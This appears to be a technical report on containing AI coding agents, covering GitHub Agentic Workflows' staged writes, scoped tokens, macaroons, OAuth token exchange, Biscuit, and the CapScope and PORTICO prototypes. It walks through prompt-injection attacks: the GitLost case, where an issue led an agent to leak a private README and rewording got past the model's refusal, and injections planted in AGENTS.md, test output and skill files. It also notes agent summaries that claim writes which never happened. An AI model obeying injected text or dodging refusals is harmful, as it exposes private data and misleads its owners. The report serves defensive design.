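GitHub Agentic Workflows hold every write until the agent has stopped running, whereas a gateway like the one in front of Jira passes on each permitted write immediately. The feature runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions in response to repository events, such as a new issue. A developer describes the task in a Markdown file with a block of settings at the top, and a compiler turns the file into an ordinary Actions workflow. The feature is now generally available, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026).

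An agent in an ordinary Actions workflow has much more power. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that everything in the workflow shares one trust domain by default, so any process on the machine can read the credentials stored in environment variables and configuration files. *GitInject* (2026), a paper on prompt injection in automated build systems, describes agents that hold the repository's token while they read issues from strangers, and that can also run shell commands and post comments. Microsoft (2026) began its research after observing injection attempts in public repositories that use AI workflows from several vendors.

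### What runs where

GitHub's *Security Architecture* and *Under the hood* describe a run in roughly this order:

1. The workflow's author lists the kinds of write that the agent may propose, such as comments or pull requests. The compiler creates a tool for each, and in strict mode it rejects a workflow that gives the agent's job write permission.
2. When an event triggers the workflow, a first job checks roles and permissions and cleans the text of the issue.
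3. The agent starts in a container behind a firewall that lets through only listed domains. Two other containers hold credentials: an MCP gateway keeps those for the MCP servers, and a proxy keeps those for the language model.
4. To read from GitHub, the agent calls GitHub's MCP server through the gateway.
5. To write, it calls a second server, called safe outputs, which only records the request in a file.
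6. After the agent exits, a detection job gives the file to a second model, with instructions to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. If it finds any, the workflow stops.
7. A separate job with write permission checks the recorded requests and carries out those that pass.

GitHub wanted its agents to have "zero access to secrets", but its *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October, bans write credentials from the agent's environment while allowing a read-only token there. That token is still worth stealing if it gives access to private repositories. The model proxy hides the key, but GitHub warns that it does not authenticate callers inside the container, so injected code could presumably still use the model at the owner's expense.

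The write job runs fixed code that decides how to use a permission. The compiler in Hardy's story also had such code, which an agent lacks. The job's token allows more than commenting, but the program that holds it performs only the operations that the workflow's author listed, regardless of what the model has read.

### One comment, from proposal to post

Suppose the payments team keeps its tickets in a private GitHub repository. Someone opens an issue there, and the agent proposes a comment that names the file that probably contains the bug.

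| Stage | GitHub credential in use | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the issue | A read token, held by the MCP gateway | Whether the author enabled this reading tool |
| Agent proposes the comment | None | The request's form, and at most 65,536 characters, 10 mentions and 50 links |
| Detection job reads the proposal | None that can write | A second model's verdict |
| Write job prepares the comment | A token with write permission for issues, not yet used | Number of comments, text, links, target repository and target issue |
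| GitHub receives the comment | The same token | The token's own permissions |

The write token is normally `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which Actions supplies automatically and can write only to the repository where the workflow runs. A team can instead give each kind of output its own GitHub App, so the step that comments gets a token for issues and the step that starts other workflows gets a different one. GitHub creates these app tokens when the job starts and revokes them when it ends, even if it fails.

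By default, the comment can go only to the issue that triggered the run. The write job takes the issue's number from the event and ignores any number the agent supplies, unless the author has explicitly let the agent choose. This default prevents text injected into one ticket from leading the agent to comment on another, which could happen under the PAY grant.

The author also sets a maximum for each kind of output. The default for comments is one per run. If the agent proposes more than the maximum, the write job rejects all of them, because carrying out only some might leave things in an inconsistent state. With the PAY limit of twenty, an agent that proposed twenty-one comments would post none, whereas a counter on a live token would let the first twenty through. Rejecting them all protects better against a flood of comments, but it also lets an attacker silence the agent, since injected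 text that makes the agent exceed the limit by one comment blocks the useful comments too.

These limits don't quite match the one in the PAY grant. They apply to each kind of output separately, so a maximum of twenty comments and twenty status changes allows forty writes. A team that wants twenty in total has to split that number between the two, perhaps as fifteen comments and five status changes. The count also restarts with each run, so if strangers can trigger runs by opening issues, ten issues allow ten times as many writes.

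For writes to other repositories, the author lists each permitted repository by its exact name, without wildcards. A list for one kind of output replaces the general list instead of narrowing it. If the list for comments names a repository, removing that repository from the general list doesn't stop comments there. An explicit list also avoids relying on the default, which the specification describes inconsistently. Without a list, all writes to other repositories are refused according to one passage and unrestricted according to another.

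The write job then cleans the text. It removes invisible characters and hidden HTML comments, and it disables mentions of most people so that the agent can't send mass notifications. It also disables a slash command at the start of a comment, because another bot might obey it and close an issue or start a deployment that the agent has no right to start. The author can limit links to certain domains, but the default list is empty and allows every domain. None of these steps detects a confidential paragraph written in plain English.

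The agent learns of some failures in time to correct them. For example, the safe outputs server immediately refuses a comment that is too long and gives the reason. But the write job runs after the agent has exited, so the agent can't correct a comment refused at that stage. Its closing summary may even mention a comment that never appeared, because it received a success message when the server recorded the request. The run's log is more reliable, and each posted comment has a footer that links to the run unless the author turns footers off. A preview mode, which lists the proposed writes without performing them, is a sensible way to begin.

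If authors configure no outputs, the compiler adds permission to create one issue per run, which may surprise them. In a public repository, this lets the agent post publicly even though nobody chose to allow it.

Code changes need more care than comments because a privileged process has to work with files that the agent controls. The specification warns that an agent could plant a folder disguised as a copy of a different repository, and that a process with a GitHub token could then run Git commands in it. GitHub's main protections are to check the compiler's record of repositories first and to check the target against the author's list before any push. The passage says that the safe outputs server holds this token, but the architecture diagram in the same document shows that server with no access to GitHub's API. A team that lets agents propose code should find out which process holds the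 token in its own setup.

### Staged writes or a short-lived token

A simpler design gives the agent a one-hour installation token for one repository, with write permission for issues. The two designs handle the same problems differently.

| Problem | Agent holds the write token | Staged writes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the agent's credential | The thief can write until the token expires or someone revokes it | The thief can read, at most |
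| Injected text leads to fifty comments | GitHub accepts them until it slows the caller down | The write job posts none |
| The agent comments on the wrong issue | GitHub accepts it | The comment goes to the triggering issue by default |
| The agent opens an issue in an unlisted public repository | May succeed, as it did for Haulos | The write job refuses, given an explicit list |
| The agent posts a false claim on the right issue | GitHub accepts it | Succeeds unless the detection model objects |
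| The agent copies private text into a permitted public comment | GitHub accepts it | Succeeds unless the detection model objects |

An ordinary gateway could perform several of these checks without staging, including the target check. Staging also allows the whole batch to be checked before the first write. A gateway that handles requests as they arrive cannot detect that the third comment is one of fifty.

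The price is delay. Nothing appears on GitHub until the agent has finished, a second model has examined the output and another job has started. The specification leaves performance out of its scope, so a team has to time its own runs. For a comment on a bug report, a few minutes rarely matter. Staging fits badly when the agent's next step depends on the result of a write:

- An agent may need to claim a ticket so that others leave it alone. With staged writes, two agents can work on the same ticket because neither claim appears until the work is done. An ordinary workflow step can post the claim before the agent starts. GitHub already does something similar with its optional "steering issue", which it creates in advance so that people can redirect the agent through comments.
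- An agent may ask the reporter a question. It can't post the question and wait, so the run has to end, and the reply has to start a new one.
- An agent may want to open a pull request, read the results of the repository's automatic tests and correct its code. It can run tests inside its container, but results that exist only after a push have to wait for the next run.

GitHub has solved one such case, in which an agent proposes an issue and then a second one that refers to the first. The agent uses a temporary identifier for the first issue, and the write job replaces it with the real number once that issue exists.

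A team that finds the delay annoying can give the agent's job direct write permission or add a job of its own, but InfoQ points out that the protections cover neither. An older GitHub guide to tokens includes an example in which the agent's job has write permission for issues. The current specification forbids this, so teams should check workflows copied from early examples.

### Which token a project board needs

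The built-in `GITHUB_TOKEN` is enough for commenting, but it cannot change fields on a GitHub Projects board, which is usually how a ticket moves to "In review". Boards sit outside any one repository and can show issues from many, so a token that can edit every issue in the payments repository may still be unable to move one on the organisation's board.

GitHub's *Authentication (Projects)* gives the tokens that work.

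| Owner of the board | Token | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| A user | Classic personal access token | The `project` scope, plus `repo` if the board includes items from private repositories |
| An organisation | Fine-grained personal access token that names the organisation as resource owner | The organisation's Projects permission, plus read access to the repositories that run the workflow |
| An organisation | GitHub App token | The organisation's Projects permission |

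A user-owned board is a poor choice for an agent's tickets. If it includes private items, the workflow needs a classic token with the `repo` scope, which covers every private repository the user can open. Moving the board to an organisation avoids the need for this token.

The organisation's token is narrower but still allows more than the task needs. Its list of repositories doesn't limit the Projects permission, which has no field for specifying a board. The token can therefore probably change the organisation's other boards, and it can move a ticket to "Done" as well as to "In review".

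Staged writes make this easier to accept. The workflow author can attach the board token only to the output that updates boards, so neither the agent nor the step that posts comments receives it. The detection job must also succeed before any write takes place, and it accepts custom steps, so a team could add a short script that stops the run if a recorded request sets any status except "In review".

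An agent that reads the board also needs a token behind the MCP gateway. The older guide uses one token with write access for both reading and updating. Reading requires only the read level of the Projects permission, as GitHub notes in its guide to automating boards, so separate tokens for reading and updating are safer.

Boards are now one of the main reasons to store a long-lived token for these workflows. Until June, workflows that used GitHub's Copilot models also needed a personal access token. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced that the built-in token could replace it.

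### GitLost: a private file in a permitted comment

In July 2026 the AI-security company Noma Security published GitLost, an attack on Agentic Workflows. In *GitLost*, Levi calls the vulnerability critical and says it let someone without credentials take data from an organisation's private repositories by posting an issue in one of its public repositories.

Noma staged the attack on its own repositories. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) explains that the workflow could read other repositories in the organisation and post public comments. The researchers opened an issue that resembled a request from a sales executive and contained a prompt injection. The agent read the README file of a private repository and posted its contents under the public issue. The Copilot model had refused the same instruction on its own, but a small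 change of wording got past the refusal.

The attacker may need a little more than Noma suggests, because the workflow started when someone assigned an issue. A stranger can open an issue in a public repository but normally can't assign it, so a maintainer or an automatic rule has to do that. Many projects assign new issues automatically, and SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) notes that the agent acted on incoming issues without a person's approval.

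The attack used the workflow's own read access, and no check compared who could see the source with who could see the comment. According to mcp.directory's *GitLost*, GitHub's MCP server held the token and ran in read-only mode. Read-only mode did not prevent the leak, because the agent only had to read the private file. The workflow was allowed to post one comment on that issue, and a comment can hold 65,536 characters, enough for most README files. Removing secrets from the text would not have helped either, since a README need not contain any.

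Noma and Expert Insights disagree about whether this was a flaw in the product. Noma calls it a vulnerability and, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, says no code change can fix it. Expert Insights blames a workflow with too many permissions and a model that the researchers could manipulate. The evidence mostly supports Expert Insights. `GITHUB_TOKEN` cannot read another private repository, so someone must have supplied a broader token.

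However, GitHub's design makes that mistake easy. According to a March 2026 version of GitHub's *Token Reference*, the MCP server checks for two stored tokens with fixed names before it falls back on `GITHUB_TOKEN`. If either exists in the repository, the server uses it, even if the workflow's file never mentions it. For example, an administrator might store a token for the whole organisation because one workflow has to copy issues between repositories. A second workflow, which answers strangers' questions, may then start reading with that token even though nobody has edited the workflow. This is ambient authority, and a reviewer who looks only at the second workflow's file won't notice it. Naming a narrow token explicitly in each workflow prevents the problem.

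Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing it. The Next Web wrote in early July that GitHub had not yet documented the problem. Callahan, in *GitLost*, reported that GitHub had issued no security advisory or public statement but had updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration. That response treats GitLost as a misconfiguration.

The October specification goes further than a warning by listing the exposure of private data in public places as a separate threat and describing a default policy that restricts where such data can go. Strict mode rejects any attempt to turn the policy off, and outside strict mode the compiler only warns. The specification doesn't connect the change to GitLost, and GitHub had promised controls based on whether a repository is public or private before Noma published its attack. Noma's claim that code cannot fix the problem is too strong,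 because a program that can't reliably recognise an injected instruction can still detect that a run has read a private repository and stop it from posting in a public one.

The new default may not have stopped GitLost, because the specification limits it to "private workflows" and Noma's workflow answered issues in a public repository. A team can test this by putting a harmless marked file in a private test repository and asking an agent in a public one to quote it.

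IT Magazine's *GitLost* lists four recommendations from Noma. Two of them, never treating users' text as trusted commands and separating that text from the agent's instructions, depend largely on how the model behaves. The other two, giving the agent the fewest permissions possible and restricting what it may post publicly, deserve most of a team's effort because ordinary code can enforce them.

Limits on where and how often an agent writes can't make up for broad read access, because they do little to control what the text reveals. The agent should therefore be able to read only what everyone who sees its output is allowed to see. That output includes the run's log, which is public in a public repository. Under this rule, an agent that answers issues in a public repository can read only public material.

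Some maintainers will want an agent to compare public bug reports with private code. They could run the workflow on a schedule in the private repository, let it read the public issues, and allow it to write only to private issues. Its log would also be private. The person who reported the bug would get no automatic reply. Injected text could still put a false statement into a private issue, but a maintainer would decide what to publish.

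## Fly.io's macaroons: tokens that their holder can narrow

GitHub issues a narrower installation token only when the app's server requests one. This is awkward when an agent delegates part of its work to a sub-agent. Suppose the agent fixing a ticket in PAY starts a sub-agent to search the project for earlier reports of the same bug. The sub-agent needs only read access for a few minutes, but the easiest option is to give it the agent's own token, which also allows commenting and changing statuses.

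A macaroon is a token that its holder can narrow without contacting the server that issued it. Deriving a weaker token from a stronger one is usually called attenuation. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presented the design, which came out of a Google research project, as an improvement on browser cookies.

### A chain of signatures

A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and one signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message and returns a short value. Nobody can compute that value without the key, and the value doesn't reveal the key.

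The server has a secret root key, *K*, for the identifier. It signs the identifier with *K*, then signs each caveat using the previous result as the key:

- *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)
- *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, first caveat)
- *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, second caveat)

The macaroon contains only the last of these values. The holder can add a caveat without *K* by signing the caveat with that value as the key and replacing the old signature with the result.

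Someone who receives a macaroon ending in *s*₂ can't remove the second caveat, because doing so requires *s*₁, which the macaroon doesn't contain and nobody can work out from *s*₂. For the same reason, they can't alter or reorder the caveats. This restricts only the recipient, because whoever derived the narrower macaroon may still have the broader one.

When a request arrives, the server finds *K* from the identifier, recomputes the chain from the caveats in the macaroon, and compares the final value with the signature. If they match, nobody has removed or altered a caveat. The server must then check the request against every caveat and refuse it if any caveat fails. Birgisson and colleagues report that López-Alt, in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (2013), proved three versions of the construction secure.

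### The PAY grant as a macaroon

Suppose the fictional company's gateway issues a macaroon for the PAY grant at 10:00. At 10:10 the agent derives a read-only, five-minute token from it for its sub-agent.

| Added by | Text signed | Key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | `id = 7f3a` | *K* | *s*₀ |
| Gateway | `project = PAY` | *s*₀ | *s*₁ |
| Gateway | `action in {read, comment, move to "In review"}` | *s*₁ | *s*₂ |
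| Gateway | `time < 10:30` | *s*₂ | *s*₃ |
| Gateway | `writes <= 20` | *s*₃ | *s*₄ |
| Agent | `action in {read}` | *s*₄ | *s*₅ |
| Agent | `time < 10:15` | *s*₅ | *s*₆ |

The agent's macaroon ends in *s*₄. The sub-agent receives the identifier, all six caveats and *s*₆. Both action caveats apply, so it can only read, and only until the earlier of the two times. If the sub-agent deletes the last two caveats, the gateway computes *s*₄, which doesn't match the *s*₆ in the macaroon, and refuses the request. The sub-agent can add `project = payroll`, but no request would satisfy both project caveats, so the macaroon would become useless.

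A macaroon has no counter, so the gateway has to store the number of writes to enforce the limit. It should record this number under the identifier, which every derived macaroon shares. If it kept a separate count for each signature, an agent could start again from zero by adding a harmless caveat, which changes the signature.

The program that starts the sub-agent should choose the extra caveats, because a model that has already read injected text might not narrow anything. That program must also keep the broader macaroon out of the sub-agent's reach, since the restriction is pointless if the sub-agent can find *s*₄ in a file on the same machine. Even then, the sub-agent's summary may carry injected text back to the main agent, which can still comment. Research systems such as CapScope and PORTICO also derive authority for sub-agents.

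Narrowing a token this often adds little delay. Birgisson and colleagues found that verifying a macaroon with four caveats added an average of 470 microseconds to a request in a test application on a local network. Adding a caveat in their Python prototype took about 55 microseconds, on hardware now more than a decade old.

### Caveats that the server does not know

Because anyone can add a caveat, a server will sometimes receive one that it doesn't understand, and it must then refuse the request. *Macaroon Caveats*, a draft for the Matrix messaging network, requires this. The request may violate the restriction that the server can't read, as Hilton explains in *It would be nice if the first-party caveats added to discharge macaroons*, a bug report about Canonical's login service.

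For example, the agent might add the caveat `issue = PAY-212` so that a sub-agent can read only one ticket. If the gateway doesn't recognise `issue` and ignores it, the sub-agent can read the whole project while the agent's developer believes otherwise. If the gateway refuses the request instead, the failure is visible and someone can fix it. A team that introduces a new kind of caveat should therefore update the gateway before the agents.

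Caveats also need care when the service gains new features. Birgisson and colleagues describe a read-only storage service that later adds a delete operation. Older macaroons may not mention operations, because reading was the only one, and so could permit deletion. Birgisson and colleagues suggest that the service refuse the new operation by default or include a version in its caveats. The PAY macaroon avoids the problem by listing the permitted actions, so new actions stay blocked.

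A macaroon with no caveats at all allows everything that its root key covers, so the gateway should refuse it.

### Third-party caveats

The gateway can check a project or a time by itself. A third-party caveat requires proof from another service, such as a login system. It works as follows:

1. Whoever adds the caveat picks a random key, *R*, and encrypts two copies of it. Only the third party can read the first copy, which also contains the condition to check. The second copy is for the server and uses the macaroon's current signature as its encryption key.
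2. The holder sends the first copy to the third party.
3. The third party checks the condition and issues a second macaroon, called a discharge, with *R* as its root key. It can add caveats of its own, such as a short expiry.
4. The holder sends both macaroons with the request. The server recomputes the signature that unlocks its copy of *R*, then uses *R* to verify the discharge.

The server never contacts the third party and doesn't need to know the condition. The holder has to bind each discharge to the main macaroon, for example by hashing the two signatures together. Otherwise, a dishonest server that received the discharge could use it elsewhere.

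Birgisson and colleagues call macaroons "credentials, not capabilities" because, with these extra conditions, holding one may not be enough to use it. The PAY macaroon is still a capability token as this report uses the term, since it carries one specific grant.

Suppose the company wants the agent to move a ticket to "In review" only after the company's test service confirms that the code passes. If the gateway adds this condition to the PAY macaroon as a caveat, the agent can't even read the ticket before the tests pass, because every caveat applies to every request. The gateway would have to issue one macaroon for reading and commenting and another for changing the status.

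### Fly.io's deployment

The most detailed public accounts of macaroons in use come from Fly.io, a hosting platform rather than a project tracker. It takes customers' programs packaged as containers and runs them as virtual machines around the world. Fly.io's API tokens had been far too powerful, and replacing them took more than two years. Thomas Ptacek, the engineer who pushed for macaroons, explains the design in *Macaroons Escalated Quickly* (2024). *Operationalizing Macaroons* (Ptacek, 2025) describes how the system has worked since.

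Fly.io's caveats follow the structure of its platform, in which organisations own apps and apps contain machines and storage volumes. A caveat can limit a token to any of these and to actions such as reading or writing. A user can turn an ordinary token into one for an auditor by adding a caveat that permits only reading. A tracker could use the same arrangement, with workspaces, projects and issues in place of organisations, apps and machines.

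Fly.io wrote its own macaroon software because the existing open-source version treated caveats as text or untyped data, and its engineers wanted caveats to be unambiguous. *resset* (2024), a package in the company's code library, includes an example in which a developer defines a new caveat type for named resources and registers it before use. A project caveat could be defined and registered the same way.

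#### One small service for verification

A server that can verify a macaroon can also create one, because both tasks need the root key. Fly.io has thousands of servers and didn't want root keys on all of them, so it verifies signatures in a separate service called tkdb. Any server can check the caveats against a request.

According to Ptacek, tkdb consists of about 5,000 lines of Go and runs on isolated hardware in the United States, Europe and Australia. It has one root key for each customer organisation. Holders derive new macaroons without contacting tkdb, so its database was only a few dozen megabytes after a couple of years. Any server can send it a token to verify, but only a handful have the key needed to request new tokens.

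An attacker who controlled tkdb could create tokens for every customer, which is the concentration of risk that critics of gateways object to. To reduce this risk, Fly.io keeps tkdb small and separate from its main API, which is more complicated and fails more often.

Contacting tkdb for every request would be slow and depend on connections across oceans, so servers cache the results. For example, a server that has verified the PAY macaroon could keep *s*₄ and continue the chain from there when the sub-agent's token arrives. Ptacek reports that more than 98% of verifications come from these caches. Only the signature check can be skipped this way. The server still has to compare the caveats with each new request, and caching that decision could recreate the kind of leak that Asana had.

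To revoke a macaroon, Fly.io adds its nonce, the random value at its start, to a revocation list. This also revokes every macaroon derived from it, because they all begin with the same nonce. Servers poll tkdb for revocations and remove the affected entries from their caches. If they lose contact with tkdb for too long, they discard the whole cache. A revoked token may therefore keep working for a while, depending on how often servers poll and how long they wait before discarding the cache. Ptacek gives neither interval.

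Revoking a macaroon by its nonce would end the main agent's access along with the sub-agent's. A company that wants to stop one task without disturbing others should issue a macaroon with a new nonce for each task and rely on short expiry for sub-agents.

#### Where third-party caveats helped

Ptacek writes that Fly.io almost left out third-party caveats and is glad it didn't. An ordinary user's macaroon has a caveat that requires a discharge from Fly.io's login service. Someone who steals only the macaroon can't use it, so it is almost safe to email. Other caveats require a login through Google or GitHub. Ptacek also built a Slack bot that issues a discharge when someone approves a request, without having to connect Fly.io's platform to Slack.

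Programs that run unattended can't log in, and Fly.io doesn't want them to store login discharges. Anyone who can satisfy the login caveat can therefore ask tkdb for a "service token" without that caveat. Because tkdb has the root key, it can remove the caveat, and it also removes the expiry. The program that receives the token can then add a caveat that ties it to one machine. An attacker who takes over a host gets only the tokens that programs have used on that host.

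A coding agent also runs unattended, but its token should expire because its task ends, whereas a hosted application may run for years. The machine caveat is more useful to copy, since a token leaked in a settings file would not work on another machine.

Fly.io's handling of customers' secrets is closer to the problem of a tracker gateway. The program that starts virtual machines runs on every host and has to read secrets such as database passwords. Its macaroon for reading them works only with a discharge from tkdb, and tkdb requires proof of permission for the particular organisation before issuing one. A company could protect its Jira keys the same way, with a key store that releases the PAY key only if the gateway also presents a developer's valid token for PAY. A thief who took over the gateway could then obtain keys only for projects with valid tokens passing through it.

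#### What Fly.io's engineers found worthwhile

Ptacek writes that "users don't really take advantage of token features", including the ability to narrow their own tokens, but that Fly.io's own software uses these features heavily and the token system has become one of the better parts of the platform. He reports that no incident in the token system has required anyone to intervene for more than a year. He also values the permanent record of token operations.

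Ptacek admits that some roles are awkward to express with caveats that can only restrict, as the test-service example shows. Fly.io also used internal database numbers in its public caveats, which a colleague still objects to. Ptacek suspects that Ben Toews, who did much of the work, has mixed feelings about the system's complexity.

This is one company's account of its own system, written by Ptacek, who proposed it, and it doesn't describe an attack that a narrowed token stopped. It is good evidence that the system runs reliably at scale, but weaker evidence of how much damage narrow tokens prevent. The customers' lack of interest matters less for agents, because the software that starts a sub-agent can narrow its token every time without anyone having to learn about caveats.

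### Asking the issuer: OAuth token exchange

A company that already uses OAuth can let its authorisation server issue the narrower token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a standard request for this. The agent sends its current token and specifies the service and scopes it wants. The server can refuse, or return a new token that may expire much sooner than the current one. In the standard's example, the new token lasts one minute.

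The request can also include a second token that identifies who will act. The server may then issue a composite token that names both the developer and the agent, which would suit a tracker that checks both, as GitLab does. The new token can also name only the developer, but then the tracker can't tell whether the developer or the agent is acting.

Token exchange does not guarantee that the new token is narrower. A macaroon's holder cannot widen it, but an authorisation server with a careless policy could accept a token for PAY and return one that also covers payroll. The request can also be too broad, because an agent that lists two rights (reading and commenting) and two services (the tracker and the wiki) is asking for both rights at both services. The server should authenticate the client, since otherwise a thief could exchange a stolen token for others.

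The new token isn't closely linked to the old one, so revoking the agent's token doesn't necessarily revoke the sub-agent's unless the company's server adds that feature. The sub-agent's token should therefore expire quickly.

Ordinary scopes may still be too coarse to name a project, as Atlassian's are. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, add a parameter called `authorization_details` for more exact permissions. A request for the sub-agent's token could include:

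```json
{
  "type": "tracker_project",
  "identifier": "PAY",
  "actions": ["read"]
}
```

The type here is invented, because each service defines its own. The draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for clients to look up what a type contains, which the standard lacks. Until services adopt something similar, an agent's developer has to learn each tracker's format from its documentation. The tracker must also enforce the details in a request, because they have no effect if it checks only the scope.

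### Verifying with a public key: Biscuit

Biscuit is a token format that keeps the macaroon's offline narrowing but replaces HMAC with public-key signatures. According to its specification, the issuer signs with a secret key, and any server can verify the token with the matching public key. The public key can't create tokens, so a company can safely copy it to thousands of servers. With Biscuit, Fly.io would not have needed a central service to check signatures, but its servers would still have needed to learn about revocations.

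A Biscuit token is a list of blocks. To add a block of further checks, the holder signs it with a temporary private key that comes with the token, then passes on a new temporary key for the next block. Removing or changing a block makes the signatures invalid. The holder can seal the token so that nobody can add more blocks, which would suit a sub-agent that should not start sub-agents of its own.

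Birgisson and colleagues considered a similar public-key design in 2014 and thought it might require too much computation. On their machine, generating a new RSA key pair took 54 milliseconds, about 20,000 times as long as one HMAC. The elliptic-curve keys that Biscuit uses take far less time to generate, so this is now a much smaller concern.

Biscuit also has a language for writing checks, based on the logic language Datalog. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) explains that a macaroon caveat is just a string of bytes, so each team has to design and test its own format. Biscuit's language saves that work, but developers have to learn it, and a server still has to supply correct facts about the request, such as which project a ticket belongs to.

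| | Macaroon | OAuth token exchange | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow the token | Any holder | The authorisation server, at a client's request | Any holder, unless someone has sealed it |
| Must the issuer be online to narrow it? | No | Yes | No |
| Who can verify it | A server with the root key, or one that has cached an earlier verification | Depends on the token's format | Any server with the public key |
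| What prevents widening | The chain of signatures | The server's policy | The chain of signatures |
| Effect of revoking the original | Ends derived tokens, if the server revokes by identifier | None on derived tokens by default | Ends derived tokens, if servers check the original's revocation identifier |

The macaroon's main weakness hardly matters for a single gateway that both issues and verifies the tokens. Biscuit becomes more attractive when several services have to verify the same token. If sub-agents are rare and the company's login system already supports token exchange, token exchange is probably the easiest choice. It also leaves a record of each narrower token at the authorisation server, whereas a holder can narrow a macaroon or a Biscuit without anyone else knowing until the narrower token is used.

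Madden's (2024) reasons not to use macaroons include a widely used library that few people like and the lack of a standard. His slides also show a compromise in which an OAuth server issues macaroons as access tokens, with scope, audience and expiry as caveats. The agent can then narrow its token offline, and the tracker's gateway can query the OAuth server for the token's validity and limits.

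## CapScope and PORTICO: authority limited to a task

A macaroon lets an agent's software narrow a token, but someone still has to decide which rights a task needs and when it stops needing them. Two research prototypes from 2026 address these decisions for agents that edit files and run commands. CapScope fixes each agent's permissions before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. PORTICO withdraws a permission when the step that needed it ends.

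### CapScope's permissions for each agent

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes a repair job that an orchestrator agent divides among sub-agents. A runner runs the failing tests and a patcher edits the code. The test output contains a prompt injection with instructions to change a signing key in an ordinary source file. Because the repair requires permission to edit source files, a single policy for the whole task would let any of the agents make this change. The runner reads the injected text but doesn't need to edit anything, so CapScope gives it no write permission.

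CapScope works inside the harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. It proceeds as follows:

1. It represents each permission as structured data, with an effect (read, write or execute) and a scope. The scope is a file or folder for reading and writing, and a list of permitted commands for executing.
2. Before any agent reads the project, a separate call to a language model predicts the permissions that the task will need. This call receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents.
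3. Ordinary code validates the prediction and compiles it into a ceiling, which is the most that any agent in the task can receive, and a set for the orchestrator's own use. The harness keeps both outside the model's context, so text that an agent reads later cannot enlarge them.
4. Before each tool call, the harness looks for a permission that covers it in the set of the agent making the call. If it finds none, it blocks the call and tells the model why.
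5. When the orchestrator delegates work, it requests permissions for the sub-agent. The harness adds any that the role requires, such as running tests, and drops whatever falls outside the ceiling.

A permission can be written as (*e*, *φ*), where *e* is the effect and *φ* is a test that accepts or rejects the arguments of a call. A permission (*e*′, *φ*′) fits under (*e*, *φ*) if *e*′ = *e* and *φ* accepts everything *φ*′ accepts. Permission to write one file therefore fits under permission to write to its folder, but not the reverse. The harness also splits compound commands and checks each part, so permission to run the test program `pytest` does not cover a second command joined to it.

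A CapScope orchestrator that lacks write permission can still grant it to the patcher, because only the ceiling limits what the orchestrator can delegate. A macaroon's holder, by contrast, can pass on only the authority it has. Injected text can't make an orchestrator without write permission edit a file directly, though it may influence what the orchestrator delegates.

### Three attacks in 75 runs

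Bouras and colleagues built CapScope on Pi, an open-source coding agent, and tested it on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They injected a request for something plausible that the repair did not need, such as running one of the project's own utilities. They placed it in a README, the instruction file AGENTS.md, a skill file (a reusable prompt stored in the project), a source comment or the test output. They ran each combination three times with the model qwen3.5-flash, 300 runs in total.

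| Condition | Attacks carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list made almost no difference because it covered familiar dangers, such as deleting folders, while the injected actions looked like normal project work. Under CapScope, the model was no more cautious and still attempted the injected action in 34 of 75 runs, but the harness let an attempt through in only three of them.

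All three came through AGENTS.md, a rate of 3 in 15 for that file. The orchestrator, which writes the subtasks and requests the permissions, normally reads this file. Bouras and colleagues explain that an attack can still succeed if a sub-agent's permissions are wider than its subtask needs, or if injected text influences which permissions it gets. In both cases, the action must fall within the ceiling.

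CapScope completed as many repairs as the shared policy did. Two of its seven failures occurred because the predicted permissions did not include editing the source. In two others, the runner proposed the right edit but the workflow did not pass it to the patcher. In the last three, the tests passed but the run reached the 15-minute time limit.

The mean time was more than double that of runs without restrictions. The median was 208 seconds, so a few very long runs account for much of the increase. In 27 of the 34 runs with an attempted attack, the model made attack calls repeatedly, which also took time. A person watching might have stopped the model after the first refused call, but the experiment did not include human approval.

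The tests covered only five small repairs and one model, and Bouras and colleagues say that larger jobs may produce more omissions in the prediction. They did not test injected text in file names, which are an input to the prediction. CapScope does not keep data confidential, since a search command can read files outside an agent's reading scope. A permitted test command runs whatever code the project contains, so the agent still needs a sandbox.

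### PORTICO and lingering authority

In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses the title phrase for a temporary permission that outlasts the subtask that justified it. Suppose an agent fixing a PAY ticket needs to read one ticket in the refunds project, and its token covers both projects for 30 minutes. If it reads the refunds ticket in the second minute, it can still open the refunds project for another 28 minutes. Text injected into a later comment could get the agent to use that access.

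PORTICO sits between the model and its tools and follows a task contract that someone has written in advance. The contract lists what the agent can use at the start, what it may request later, which events end each extra permission, and what it may never use. In Santos-Grueiro's main example, an agent adds a timeout setting to one source file and has to carry it into a second:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file and its tests.
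2. It requests access to the second file. PORTICO finds a matching rule in the contract and issues handles, which are references to one file and one kind of access.
3. The agent reads and edits the second file through these handles.
4. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handles and removes them from the options that the model sees.
5. If the agent tries an old handle, PORTICO refuses, although the model may still remember the file's name.

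The handles mean nothing outside PORTICO, which looks each one up in its own records. Only trusted events, such as a test run that PORTICO started or a person's decision, can end or renew a permission. The model cannot do either by saying that it has finished a step or that it needs the permission back.

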